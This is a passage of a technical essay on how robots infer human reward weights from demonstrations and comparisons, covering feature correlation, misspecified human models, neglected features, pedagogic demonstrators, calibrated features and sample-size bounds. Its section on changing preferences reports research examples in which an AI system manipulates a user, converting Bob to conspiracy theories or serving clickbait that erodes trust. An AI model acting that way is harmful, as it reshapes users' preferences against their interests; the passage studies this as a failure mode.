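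### Features that move together

Even four weights can be hard to infer. In the earlier example, one answer raised the robot's probability that only the laptop mattered from 0.5 to 0.953. Now suppose that A is better than B on both distances, with φ(A) − φ(B) = (0.6, 0.5), and that the user again picks A, with β still 5.

- If w = (1, 0), the probability of picking A is 0.953, as before.
- If w = (0, 1), it is 1 / (1 + e^(−2.5)) = 0.924.

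The new belief is 0.953 / (0.953 + 0.924) = 0.508, so the robot has learned almost nothing from an honest answer. It would need about 99 answers in a row for A to reach 0.953, the belief that a single answer produced before. A run that long is unlikely, since even a user who cares only about the laptop would pick B about one time in twenty. Each answer for B cancels roughly 15 answers for A.

With more hypotheses, different weights can give an answer the same probability, because that probability depends only on w·[φ(A) − φ(B)], which here is 0.6w₁ + 0.5w₂. This equals 0.55 for a user who weights both distances at 0.5, and also for a user with weights of 0.95 and −0.04, who cares a great deal about the laptop and would slightly prefer the arm to come closer to them. Repeating the question cannot distinguish these two users.

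The person at the coffee table sits beside the laptop, so moving the cup away from one usually moves it away from the other. If the two distances were always equal, only the sum of their weights would affect behaviour, and any way of dividing that sum would fit the demonstrations equally well. The robot could carry coffee well until the person moved to the other side of the table. The division would then affect which path the robot chose, and the old demonstrations would not help determine it. Learning the separate weights requires trajectories in which the distances differ, which can be found by rearranging the table or choosing better questions.

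### Preferences and mistakes

So far we have assumed that the robot knows how the person turns preferences into behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a robot that lacks this knowledge. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's reward into a policy, including all of the person's biases and errors.

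1. A person's policy is the product of a planner and a reward, and an observer sees only the policy.
2. Any reward fits any policy, given a suitable planner. For instance, a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy.
3. The observer might therefore look for the simplest explanation, meaning the planner and reward that the shortest computer program can describe.
4. Some absurd explanations are about as short as possible. Every explanation must reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. A few extra lines turn that program into a planner that ignores a reward of zero, or into a reward of 1 for whatever the person does.
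5. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves behaviour the same and adds almost nothing to the program. Ana may want to protect the laptop and be good at it, or she may want to soak it and choose the worst possible way of doing so.
6. The explanation that people would consider reasonable is probably longer, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour cannot identify the true reward, and that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, which cannot come from observation alone. Observing behaviour in more environments doesn't help, because a planner that does the opposite of what its reward recommends can do so in every environment. The method of Cao and colleagues therefore cannot distinguish this planner from one that follows the opposite reward.

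Some of the steps are better supported than others. The second has a short proof, and the fourth and fifth hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations are easy to write. The sixth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples such as anchoring, where the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But even without the sixth step, the argument is a problem for inferring rewards, because if a reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple, we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

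One reply is that modest assumptions about people are enough in practice. The noisily rational model with β above zero excludes an Ana who wants to soak the laptop, because it makes better trajectories more likely than worse ones. People also judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept much of this. They take the agreement as a sign that people share normative assumptions, and they hope that a few minimal ones, together with enough data, will resolve the remaining ambiguity.

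The reply is convincing against the absurd explanations, but whether the robot also gets the weights right depends on how much harm a slightly wrong assumption does. Suppose Ana cares only about distance from the laptop, but the arm blocks her view of it and she consistently misjudges which trajectory passes further from it. Shown the original pair, with a difference of (0.6, −0.6), she picks B every time. After ten answers, the robot calculates odds of about ten trillion to one that she cares only about distance from the person. Random slips tend to cancel out as answers accumulate, but a systematic error makes the robot more and more certain of the wrong weights.

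Skalse and Abate studied this problem in general in their 2024 paper. They suppose that the robot has the wrong model of how a person produces behaviour, but has unlimited data and finds a reward that fits perfectly under that model. They then ask how far this reward can be from the true one. Their measure of distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. Ordinary distance between two lists of rewards would be a poor measure, because multiplying a reward by 100 moves it far away without changing how it ranks policies, and a tiny reward is close to its negative, which ranks them in the opposite order. Skalse and Abate criticise a 2022 analysis by Hong and colleagues for using such a distance, and for assuming that a single reward fits the data best. With their own measure, they find that very mild errors in the model of the person can produce very large errors in the reward.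 They also examine models that are right except for a parameter, such as the discount factor.

This is a serious objection to the claim that modest assumptions are enough, but it doesn't refute it. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward in the set under consideration. When the guarantee fails, a mild error badly distorts at least one reward, but perhaps not the typical one. Their framework also allows for prior knowledge, such as that the reward depends on only a few features, and a smaller set of possible rewards may leave less room for error. But successful predictions support that claim less than they seem to. The taxi model predicted routes well, but a robot with the wrong model of a driver can predict familiar behaviour perfectly and still infer the wrong reward. A better test is to check the predictions under new conditions, or to ask the person.

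### Indifference or inattention

People demonstrating a task often neglect something they care about. Suppose that in five demonstrations Ana keeps the cup almost perfectly upright, but its total distance from the laptop varies between 0.6 and 1.8. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy guiding a heavy arm and watching the cup to pay attention to it.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a paper from May 2026, model this by giving each feature its own rationality parameter:

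P(τ) ∝ exp( β₁w₁φ₁(τ) + β₂w₂φ₂(τ) + … )

A high βᵢ means the person reliably acts on feature i. If βᵢ is zero, the demonstrations contain no information about wᵢ, and the feature is underspecified. Only the product βᵢwᵢ affects the probabilities, so the model predicts exactly the same demonstrations whether the person cares about the laptop but neglects it (β = 0, w = 0.8) or doesn't care about it (β = 5, w = 0). This ambiguity is a small version of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. A robot that assumes the same high β for every feature will conclude that the laptop doesn't matter.

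Merker and colleagues look for neglected features by measuring how much each feature's total varies across the demonstrations. If Ana's five totals are 1.8, 0.9, 1.4, 0.6 and 1.6 for distance from the laptop, and 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 2.9 and 3.0 for uprightness, the variances are 0.248 and 0.003. The raw numbers are hard to compare because some features naturally vary more than others. The method therefore proceeds in five steps:

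1. Simulate demonstrators who attend to every possible combination of features, and record how much each feature varies when they attend to it and when they ignore it.
2. For every possible set of neglected features, calculate how probable the person's variances would be, and pick the most probable set. A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, such as distance from the fork.
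3. Name the neglected features to the person, for example by saying that the robot is uncertain about distance to the laptop.
4. Collect more demonstrations that focus on those features.
5. Fit one set of weights to all the demonstrations, with a low β for the named features in the original demonstrations and a high β in the new ones. For the other features, do the reverse.

High variance in a feature doesn't show whether the person was indifferent to it or neglected it. The robot can only use the variance to choose what to ask about, and it needs the person's response to tell the two apart. The calculation also treats the variances of different features as independent. If the laptop is beside the person, someone who attends only to keeping away from the person may also keep a steady distance from the laptop, and the robot will wrongly conclude that they attended to both.

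In simulation, a robot with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more recovered the reward better when it asked about the features it had detected than when it asked about random features. The size of the advantage depended on which features the simulated user had neglected. Neglecting height above the table did little harm, because trajectories that were good on the other three features tended to be good on height too.

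Merker and colleagues then tested the requests on 12 people with a real Franka arm. Each participant taught the robot under three conditions, in which it asked for demonstrations without guidance, first moved according to its current reward, or named the feature it was uncertain about. That feature was distance from the person in one task and distance from the laptop in the other. Participants gave three demonstrations per task, which the researchers combined with a fixed set of initial ones. They scored each learned reward by the average true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest, as a share of the whole range available.

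| Before asking for demonstrations, the robot | Change in normalised reward | Workload score | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| showed its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature was the only condition that improved the reward on average, and it did better than the other two by a statistically significant margin. The effect was small, however, as the best and worst conditions differed by only about 4% of the range. Differences in workload and preference were not significant.

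Much of the gain came from step 5. When Merker and colleagues weighted all the demonstrations equally, naming the feature changed the reward by −0.017, no better than the other conditions. When they applied the special weighting in every condition, the conditions no longer differed significantly. They reply that the weighting is justified only after an explanation, because otherwise the robot has no reason to think that the person attended to that feature. This is fair, but the study still supports the whole procedure better than it supports the idea that explanations make demonstrations themselves more informative.

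With guidance, participants' average distance from the named object hardly changed, but the differences between participants grew. In the task about distance from the person, the standard deviation rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 with it. Merker and colleagues suggest that the request was ambiguous, so some participants showed the robot a comfortable working distance while others moved the arm as far away as they could.

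The study also made the problem easier than it would be at home. The explanation always named the right feature, so the variance test did not affect the result. And the researchers assigned the objectives, reminding participants before each condition to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Nobody was supposed to be indifferent to the laptop, so the study could not test whether the robot would recognise a person who did not care about it.

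## Whether a person has an internal reward function to find

Merker and colleagues could score what their robot had learned because they had told each participant what to care about. Nobody gives Ana a set of weights at home, and it isn't obvious that she has any. Saying she has an "internal reward function" could mean that her mind computes a number for each way of carrying the cup and steers her towards the higher numbers. It could also mean only that w·φ(τ) summarises her choices well enough to predict what she will do, whatever goes on in her head.

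Economists have often been content to use values as a summary of behaviour. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, recall Milton Friedman's comparison with a skilled billiards player, who makes shots as if he had a sophisticated grasp of geometry but doesn't need one. Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain routinely computes values. Neuroscientists have found many neurons whose activity rises and falls with the value of what is on offer, especially in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. In an early experiment, however, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. That looks more like a comparison between the options than a fixed value for each one.

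Experiments that interfere with the orbitofrontal cortex have had mixed results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues had earlier switched off its lateral part in rats. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), they switched off the medial part, and the rats' choices between goods did not change. However, *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* cites evidence that electrically stimulating the region can bias choices.

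A preference could also be real without being a number in a particular part of the brain. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2015) argue that preferences are real phenomena that we cannot observe directly, like electrons, and not just redescriptions of behaviour. They also reject the idea that economists should explain behaviour by brain processes.

Robots need only the summary for most uses of an inferred reward. Ziebart and colleagues predicted taxi routes without assuming anything about drivers' brains. Abbeel and Ng's method doesn't need a true reward either. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the method's "reward function" as a classifier that distinguishes the person's behaviour from the robot's. Planning for a rearranged table is harder because the summary has to stay accurate when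 the situation changes, but it still doesn't require Ana to have a reward number in her head.

But for a robot to correct Ana's mistakes, we have to suppose that she wants something her choices can fail to express. If the weights only summarise what she does, they include any habit of brushing past the laptop, and we have no basis for calling that habit a mistake.

Even if the brain has a reward function, it might be the wrong thing to look for. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin takes a human reward function to be an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as good or bad for the purpose of learning. This would cover food and injury, but not books, ice cream or, presumably, laptops, which people have to learn to value. Butlin adds that the brain may have several learning systems with different reward functions, or none that fits the theory.

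### Preferences constructed on the spot

Hayden and Niv recount that different ways of measuring how much someone values the same thing give different answers, which a single value function would not produce. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic concluded that people often have no stored value to report and instead construct a preference when someone asks for it. If so, a robot that asks Ana to compare two trajectories may infer different weights from one that asks her for a demonstration.

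People can also follow rules of thumb that lead them to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No weights can reproduce these preferences, because w·φ(A) would have to be larger than itself. People are probably even less likely to have an internal reward function for an unfamiliar task, since those who customise a new robot tend to explore before they know what they want.

But a constructed preference need not be arbitrary. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people build their preferences from reasons and values. Ana may never have compared two paths for a robot arm, but she already knows that coffee ruins laptops. If she draws on the same few considerations each time, four weights may summarise her answers well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favour models that give more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation, which would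 reduce the influence of first guesses.

This reply supports treating a reward function as a summary of a person's behaviour, but not as a number stored in their head. It can be tested by checking whether weights learned from comparisons also predict Ana's demonstrations. If they do, the way of asking matters little. But a designer can't let the weights change with every question. Hayden and Niv warn that if value can depend on recent events in whatever way the choices require, it will fit any behaviour and so explain nothing.

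### Preferences that change

Even if Ana has settled weights today, they may be different next year, when the laptop is old. A robot can deal with that by learning them again, but the problem is harder when the robot itself causes the change.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to include the person's state of mind, which determines how the person evaluates the system's actions and can be changed by them. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would now rate the exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would rate further exposure at +100. If the system maximises the total of Bob's ratings at each moment, exposing him loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on every later one, so over three steps or more its best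 policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

If the system modelled Bob's state of mind as part of the situation, it could predict what he will come to like, but somebody would still have to decide whether to judge the result by his earlier or later preferences. If it always used his initial preferences and first met him as a conspiracy theorist, it would try to reconvert him whenever he recovered. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, who wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable.

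Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives of this kind and find problems with all of them. Some objectives reward the system for influencing people in ways they would object to. Others are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. One of these requires every possible version of the person to rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as its inaction.

How much this matters for a robot depends on what it can gain by changing someone. An arm that plans one short trip across a table has little time to benefit from altering Ana's tastes. But a short planning horizon does not remove the risk entirely. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which a short-sighted system chooses because it satisfies the user at once and erodes their trust only later. The same could happen with an arm that learns from Ana over many months, since its behaviour may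 change what she is used to. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people can help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

### Values that one number cannot hold

A weighted sum either ranks one option above another or scores them equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some choices fit neither description. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may find neither option better, without finding the two equally good. If the options were truly tied, a small pay rise in the new country would settle the choice, but it probably wouldn't. The noisily rational model treats an evenly split person as having a tie, so it predicts that any such pay rise will make moving more likely than staying.

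Rewards that depend only on the present moment are also poorly suited to cases where earlier events matter. If a robot has promised to serve Ana before Ben, the same act of serving Ben can keep or break the promise, depending on whether the robot has already served Ana. The designer has to include the promise in the state or make it a feature of the whole trajectory.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to making a person's preferences the target at all. When people rate a robot, they usually judge how well it does a particular job, and the standards for a job don't all come from the person being served. If Ana were angry with Ben and wanted the arm to spill coffee on him, a robot that had learned her reward function perfectly would do it, but a good assistant might refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore argue that AI systems should be aligned with standards that suit their roles and are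 negotiated by the people affected. An assistant would still learn its user's preferences, but would use them as information about how to help.

One could reply that each value can be a feature, with weights for the trade-offs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this reply has considerable merit but is too simple. Judging helpfulness, for example, means working out what someone was trying to do and whether the action helped, so it is not a measurement like distance from a laptop. Adding features also doesn't help if the person cannot say how one value trades off against another.

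Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the objection has much less force in small tasks. They think a single reward can be appropriate where people are willing to trade off their values, as in buying groceries or planning a trip. Carrying coffee seems to be another such task, since Ana can decide how long a detour is worth taking to protect her laptop. A ban on spilling coffee on Ben can be a fixed limit that her weights don't affect.

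### People who teach

The noisily rational model treats a demonstration as an attempt to do the task well. But if Ana knows the robot is learning, she may do the task less well to teach the robot more effectively. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised, both players receive the person's reward but only the person knows the reward function, so the person has a reason to teach.

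In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, in any mix of staples and paperclips. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the person and a paperclip 0.49:

- Two staples are worth 1.02. A robot that takes them at face value makes 90 more, worth 45.9.
- One item of each kind is worth 1.00. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

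The person gains 4.1 by giving up 0.02. A robot that assumes people simply maximise their own reward will do the right thing here but wrongly infer that the person values the two items equally.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid, with 500 random reward functions and either three or ten features. A demonstrator that only maximised reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there. One that was teaching also visited other good areas, and the robot then inferred the reward more accurately and performed better. The demonstrators were programs, so the result doesn't show how often people teach this way.

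*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows why it is risky for a robot to assume that a person is teaching it. Suppose a robot knows it may use the pavement but doesn't know whether it may also walk on the grass. If both are allowed, a person who is just walking picks either with equal probability, while a teacher always picks the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts out giving an even chance that grass is allowed, then sees the person on the pavement. If it assumes the person is just walking, that probability falls to one third. If it assumes the person is teaching, the probability falls to zero, which is a serious mistake if the person was just walking.

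Milli and Dragan prove that this error is always at least as bad as the opposite one. A "literal" robot is one that assumes people simply do the task.

1. With a literal robot, a teacher does at least as well as someone who is just doing the task, since teaching is meant to improve what that robot learns.
2. Someone who is just doing the task does at least as well with a literal robot as with one that expects teaching, because the literal robot's assumption is correct.
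3. So a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching from someone who is just doing the task.

They then used demonstrations from 60 people on a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or dangerous, which gives eight possible rewards. Some participants were only earning points for themselves, and others knew that a learner would see their demonstration. The literal robot inferred the reward more accurately even from people who were trying to teach, though in that group the difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people vary, since the teaching model described only 70% of those trying to teach better than the literal model did. The evidence is limited because there were only eight rewards to choose from and participants believed they were teaching another person.

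A robot can often cope with teaching by ignoring it, but Milli and Dragan found that a model that better predicts a person's choices can be worse for inferring their weights. In a small constructed example, one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does, yet gives the true objectives a lower probability. The better predictor treats an ambiguous action as equally likely under both objectives, so a robot that uses it learns nothing from that action.

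Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the person knows their reward and that it stays fixed. It therefore addresses the objection about teaching, but not the objections that people construct their preferences and that those preferences change.

### When the stove is hot

Preferences can also seem to change within a single afternoon. Ana doesn't mind the arm passing over a cold stove, but she wants it to keep well away from a hot one. If the feature is distance from the stove and its weight is fixed, an extra ten centimetres is worth the same at any temperature, so the robot would either take pointless detours around a cold stove or pass too close to a hot one.

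Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, suggest that Ana's underlying preference for safety stays the same, and that heat changes how much distance matters to safety. They keep the weights fixed and replace each feature with a calibrated feature, φ′, which depends on the original feature and the rest of the state:

R(s) = w₁φ′₁(φ₁(s), s) + w₂φ′₂(φ₂(s), s) + …

Suppose Ana's weight on stove distance is 0.8. With the stove off, the calibrated feature might be 1 at every distance, so moving away gains her nothing. With the stove on high, it might be 0.1 close by and 0.9 further off, so moving away is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. (These numbers are invented.)

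To learn a calibrated feature, the robot shows the person two states and asks which one respects that feature better. The person can also answer that the two are equal, which teaches the robot that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off. The robot trains a neural network on these answers using the Bradley–Terry model. It then asks which states the person prefers overall and learns the weights from those answers.

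Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. The weight of the block, the fullness of the cup, the sharpness of the utensil and the heat of the stove affected how much the other features mattered. They compared their method with ones that learn a general representation from preferences on 1, 10, 25 or 50 training tasks, measuring how often each learned reward picked the better of two states. When context affected one feature, each method first received 100 answers to learn its representation. With a further 5 to 10 preference questions about a new task, calibrated features gave up to 15% better accuracy. The method matched the alternatives' accuracy with a tenth as many preference questions, not counting the initial 100 answers.

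The comparison's design favours calibrated features in two ways. First, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues assumed that users could say which feature depended on context, so all 100 answers went to that feature. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features and each method had 300 initial answers. Second, the simulated users' true rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, as the method assumes.

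Twelve people then taught the robot how the sharpness of a utensil and the heat of a stove should affect its distance from a person and from the stove. They answered 100 questions per feature and rated versions trained on the first 25, the first 50 and all 100 answers, without knowing which was which. They rated every trained version significantly above the original feature. Ratings rose between 25 and 50 answers, then levelled off.

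The participants differed in how they thought the situation should change a feature, and they might also have given it different weights. For distance from a person, six shared one general pattern and the other six described five variations on it. For distance from the stove, seven shared a pattern and five had their own.

This suggests that calibration moves much of the difficulty from the weights into the features. If heat makes stove distance twice as important to Ana, doubling the weight and doubling the feature give the same reward, so we can't tell from her choices which one changed. Because each calibrated feature can depend on the whole state, a flexible enough feature could even contain the entire reward, and its weight would never have to change. Keeping the weights fixed is therefore a modelling decision, and its success would not show that Ana has a fixed underlying preference.

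The decision can still be a good one. Once the robot has learned how heat affects the stove-distance feature, it can reuse that knowledge when Ana is in a hurry and puts more weight on speed. This would fail if being in a hurry also changed how hot a stove has to be before she worries about it. The simulations could not reveal this failure because they kept each simulated user's calibrated features the same across tasks, and the study with people did not test new tasks.

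### From carrying a cup to a person's values

For carrying a cup, the model only has to summarize Ana's choices well enough to predict them in the situations the robot will meet. Her preferences may be partly constructed, but the considerations behind them are few and familiar. The task is short, she will trade one consideration off against another, and calibrated features can account for some changes of context. Whether Ana's brain contains a number for each trajectory matters little if the robot's predictions stay accurate after the laptop moves or a week passes.

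These advantages disappear as the robot takes on a wider range of tasks. A household assistant that plans Ana's week will face choices she has never considered. Her values may not be comparable in those choices, and the assistant's advice may change what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rewards learned from judgments in one context are unlikely to generalise to others. How Ana wants her coffee carried is poor evidence of how she would weigh her career against her friendships, and more demonstrations of carrying the cup wouldn't make it better evidence.

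Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* distinguishes more ambitious aims from the minimalist one of tying AI to some plausible account of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes. An inferred reward can serve a modest aim like this in a task with clear limits. But there may be no single fixed reward function that captures a person's values as a whole. The objections about change and conflicting values would remain even if the robot had unlimited data and perfect features.

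## Why features affect how fast a robot adapts

A robot learning how Ana wants her coffee carried has neither unlimited data nor perfect features. It has the features its designer chose and a few minutes of her attention. The claim that good features largely determine how quickly it adapts to her rests on four premises:

1. Once the features are fixed, adapting to a person means estimating k weights, one for each feature.
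2. The amount of evidence a robot needs grows with k.
3. Each answer, correction or demonstration provides little evidence.
4. People provide only a few of them.

If all four premises are true, a robot can learn Ana's weights in one sitting with four well-chosen features but not with a hundred features. The first is true by definition whenever the reward is a weighted sum. The fourth also has good support. When Dennler and colleagues let 25 people customise four signals for a household robot, each participant chose among sets of three options only about 15 times and browsed a library of behaviours for the rest of the session. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) needed about 30 minutes of each user's time to teach a seven-jointed arm a single reaching task. The other two premises are less certain because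 they depend on more than the number of features.

### What makes features good

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed over 100 papers and proposed four criteria for a robot's features. Dennler and colleagues give them short names:

- Complete features capture everything the person cares about in the task.
- Simple features need only a weighted sum to express what the person wants.
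- Minimal features are few and leave out anything irrelevant.
- Explainable features are ones the robot can describe or show to the person.

Features can be complete without being simple. Suppose Ben wants the arm to stay half a metre away, because closer is unpleasant and further is awkward. The arm's distance from Ben contains all the information the robot needs, but no weight on that distance makes half a metre the best choice. If the designer instead uses the size of the difference between that distance and half a metre, a negative weight makes half a metre best. Adding the distances to the apple, the bowl, the fork and the marker would leave the features complete and simple but no longer minimal.

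Bobu and colleagues combine the first three criteria in one formula. If φ_H stands for the features the person uses and φ_R for the robot's, the quality of the robot's features is

−min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ × (number of features in φ_R)

F is a table of numbers that turns the robot's features into weighted sums. The formula takes the table that best reproduces the person's features, adds up the squared errors over all situations, and subtracts a penalty λ for each feature the robot uses. It has no term for explainability, but Bobu and colleagues expect that to follow with almost no extra work when the conversion is easy, because the robot can then show the person examples labelled with its estimates of their features. The formula defines the goal, but nobody can compute it for Ana because her features, φ_H, can't be observed directly.

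Researchers can measure more directly how well a robot has learned the weights of a simulated user, because they chose those weights themselves. The usual measure is the alignment score, the cosine of the angle between the estimated weights w and the true weights w*:

alignment = w·w* / (‖w‖ × ‖w*‖)

A score of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and random guesses score zero on average. A robot that served Ana using Ben's weights would score 0.63, yet it would choose path B when she prefers path A. So a robot with a middling score can still choose badly, and some researchers also report regret, which is how much true reward the person loses because the robot acts on its estimate.

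Features affect both how fast the alignment score rises and how high it can go. Suppose someone's true weights are 0.6 on distance from the laptop and −0.8 on motor noise. A robot that cannot measure noise does best by putting all its weight on the laptop, which gives an alignment of 0.6. It may reach that score after a few answers, but more answers won't raise it. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) makes the same point more generally: choosing a finite set of features limits which reward functions the robot can learn. A robot can still perform well if its features capture the reward closely enough. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward differs only slightly from a weighted sum of the features in every state, their method loses only a correspondingly small amount of performance.

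Speed alone is therefore a poor reason to choose a set of features. A robot whose only feature was the cup's uprightness might need only one or two answers to learn all it could.

### How many demonstrations are enough

For demonstrations, the premise that more features require more evidence has a theorem behind it. Abbeel and Ng proved that their method comes within ε of the person's performance, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

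m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

The proof works by making sure that the robot's estimate of the person's feature expectations is accurate enough:

1. Multiplying each discounted feature total by 1 − γ puts it between 0 and 1. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, then says that the average over m demonstrations is wrong by more than τ with probability at most 2exp(−2τ²m).
2. The probability that at least one of k features is wrong by more than τ is at most k times as large.
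3. If each of k features is wrong by e, the whole list is wrong by a distance of e√k. To keep that distance below ε/2, which leaves the other half of ε for the search for a policy, each error must be below ε/(2√k). This corresponds to τ = ε(1 − γ)/(2√k).
4. Setting 2k × exp(−2τ²m) equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

Abbeel and Ng limit the reward at each step to 1, so no policy can collect more than 1/(1 − γ) in total. Setting ε(1 − γ) = 0.1 allows the robot to fall short by a tenth of that maximum. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 4,060 demonstrations for four features and 100,450 for 64.

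The theorem shows that 4,060 demonstrations are sufficient even in the worst case, not that a person must give that many. Its bound is also looser than it needs to be. The theorem assumes that the sizes of the true weights add up to at most 1, so the gap in value can't exceed the largest error in any single feature. A method that matched features by their largest error could therefore skip step 3 and would need about 1,015 demonstrations for four features and 1,570 for 64, so the number would grow only with the logarithm of k. The theorem is thus weak evidence that extra features greatly increase the number of demonstrations needed, at least when the aim is to match the person's performance and not to find the weights.

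Abbeel and Ng also tested the effect of surplus features. They divided a grid of 128 by 128 squares into 64 blocks and gave the robot one feature per block, which recorded whether the robot was in that block. Each block had a one in ten chance of carrying a reward. The demonstrator behaved optimally, although 30% of moves failed and went in a random direction. Abbeel and Ng ran their algorithm once with all 64 features and once with only the features of the rewarded blocks, still without revealing the sizes of the rewards.

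The algorithm needed fewer demonstrations with the shorter list. Even with all 64 features, it came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations, while methods that imitated the demonstrator directly needed far more. This was an easy test of surplus features, however, because the blocks didn't overlap. On a real table, distance from the apple may rise and fall with distance from the laptop, and the robot can then wrongly attribute the laptop's importance to the apple.

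### How much an answer can tell the robot

Comparisons are easier to give than demonstrations, but Palan and colleagues point out that the robot then has to learn a continuous reward function from yes-or-no answers. We can estimate how many answers it needs by counting bits. A comparison between two trajectories can provide at most one bit, which is the information in the toss of a fair coin.

Suppose the robot must estimate the direction of w to within 0.1 radians, or just under six degrees. With k features, the direction has k − 1 degrees of freedom. Each has roughly ten distinguishable settings, so there are about 10^(k−1) possible directions, and identifying one takes (k − 1) × log₂(10) bits.

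A ranking provides more information than a comparison. Five behaviours can be ordered in 120 ways, so ranking them gives at most log₂(120) = 6.9 bits. Choosing the best of three gives at most 1.6 bits, and took participants in Dennler and colleagues' study 27 seconds on average. The table shows the smallest number of rankings that could be enough, and how long the equivalent choices among three would take at 27 seconds each.

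| Features | Bits needed | Rankings of five | Time spent choosing among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 3 minutes |
| 64 | 209 | 31 | 1 hour |
| 128 | 422 | 62 | 2 hours |

To test features they had learned from data, Dennler and colleagues asked 42 people to each make ten rankings of five behaviours. Ten rankings provide at most 69 bits of information, about a sixth of the estimated amount needed for their largest feature sets, which had 128 features.

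This is a rough estimate, and it could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that every answer is as informative as possible, which is too optimistic. In the earlier example with two hypotheses about the user, the answer to the well-chosen question gave 0.72 bits of information, while the answer to the question in which both distances changed together gave only 0.0025 bits. The features and the user were the same both times, so the choice of trajectories alone changed the information in an answer by a factor of nearly 300.

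The estimate is too pessimistic because it assumes that the robot knows nothing about the weights beforehand. Suppose the robot knew that only four of the 128 features mattered to Ana, but not which four. There are about 10.7 million possible sets of four, so identifying the right one would take 23 bits, and learning the four weights would take another 10. The total would fall from 422 bits to 33 without any change to the features. The target is also strict. Being within 0.1 radians requires an alignment score of at least 0.995, and a robot may not need to be that accurate to carry coffee well.

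The premise that each interaction provides little evidence applies less well to demonstrations. A demonstration picks out one trajectory from an enormous number, so it can provide a lot of evidence about the weights, though this evidence is less reliable if the person struggles to control the arm. Palan and colleagues therefore start with demonstrations and refine the result with comparisons. Bıyık also found that this combination speeds up learning.

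### Better questions about more features

If the choice of question matters so much, a good way of choosing questions might make up for a long list of features. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, compared three ways of choosing the trajectories that a person ranks:

- Information gain picks trajectories that the robot's current estimate scores about equally but that differ a lot from one another, so the answer breaks a tie.
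- CMA-ES, a standard search algorithm, samples trajectories around its current best guess and moves the guess towards those the person ranks highly. The samples often look alike, which makes them hard to rank.
- CMA-ES-IG, the new method, draws a large sample in the same way, sorts it into clusters and shows the person the centre of each cluster.

The simulation had 100 users, each of whom ranked four trajectories 30 times and sometimes made mistakes. The table gives the alignment score averaged over the 30 rankings, so methods that learn early score higher.

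| Method | 4 features | 8 features | 16 features | 32 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.928 | 0.849 | 0.606 | 0.374 |
| CMA-ES | 0.908 | 0.847 | 0.692 | 0.457 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.882 | 0.810 | 0.718 | 0.517 |

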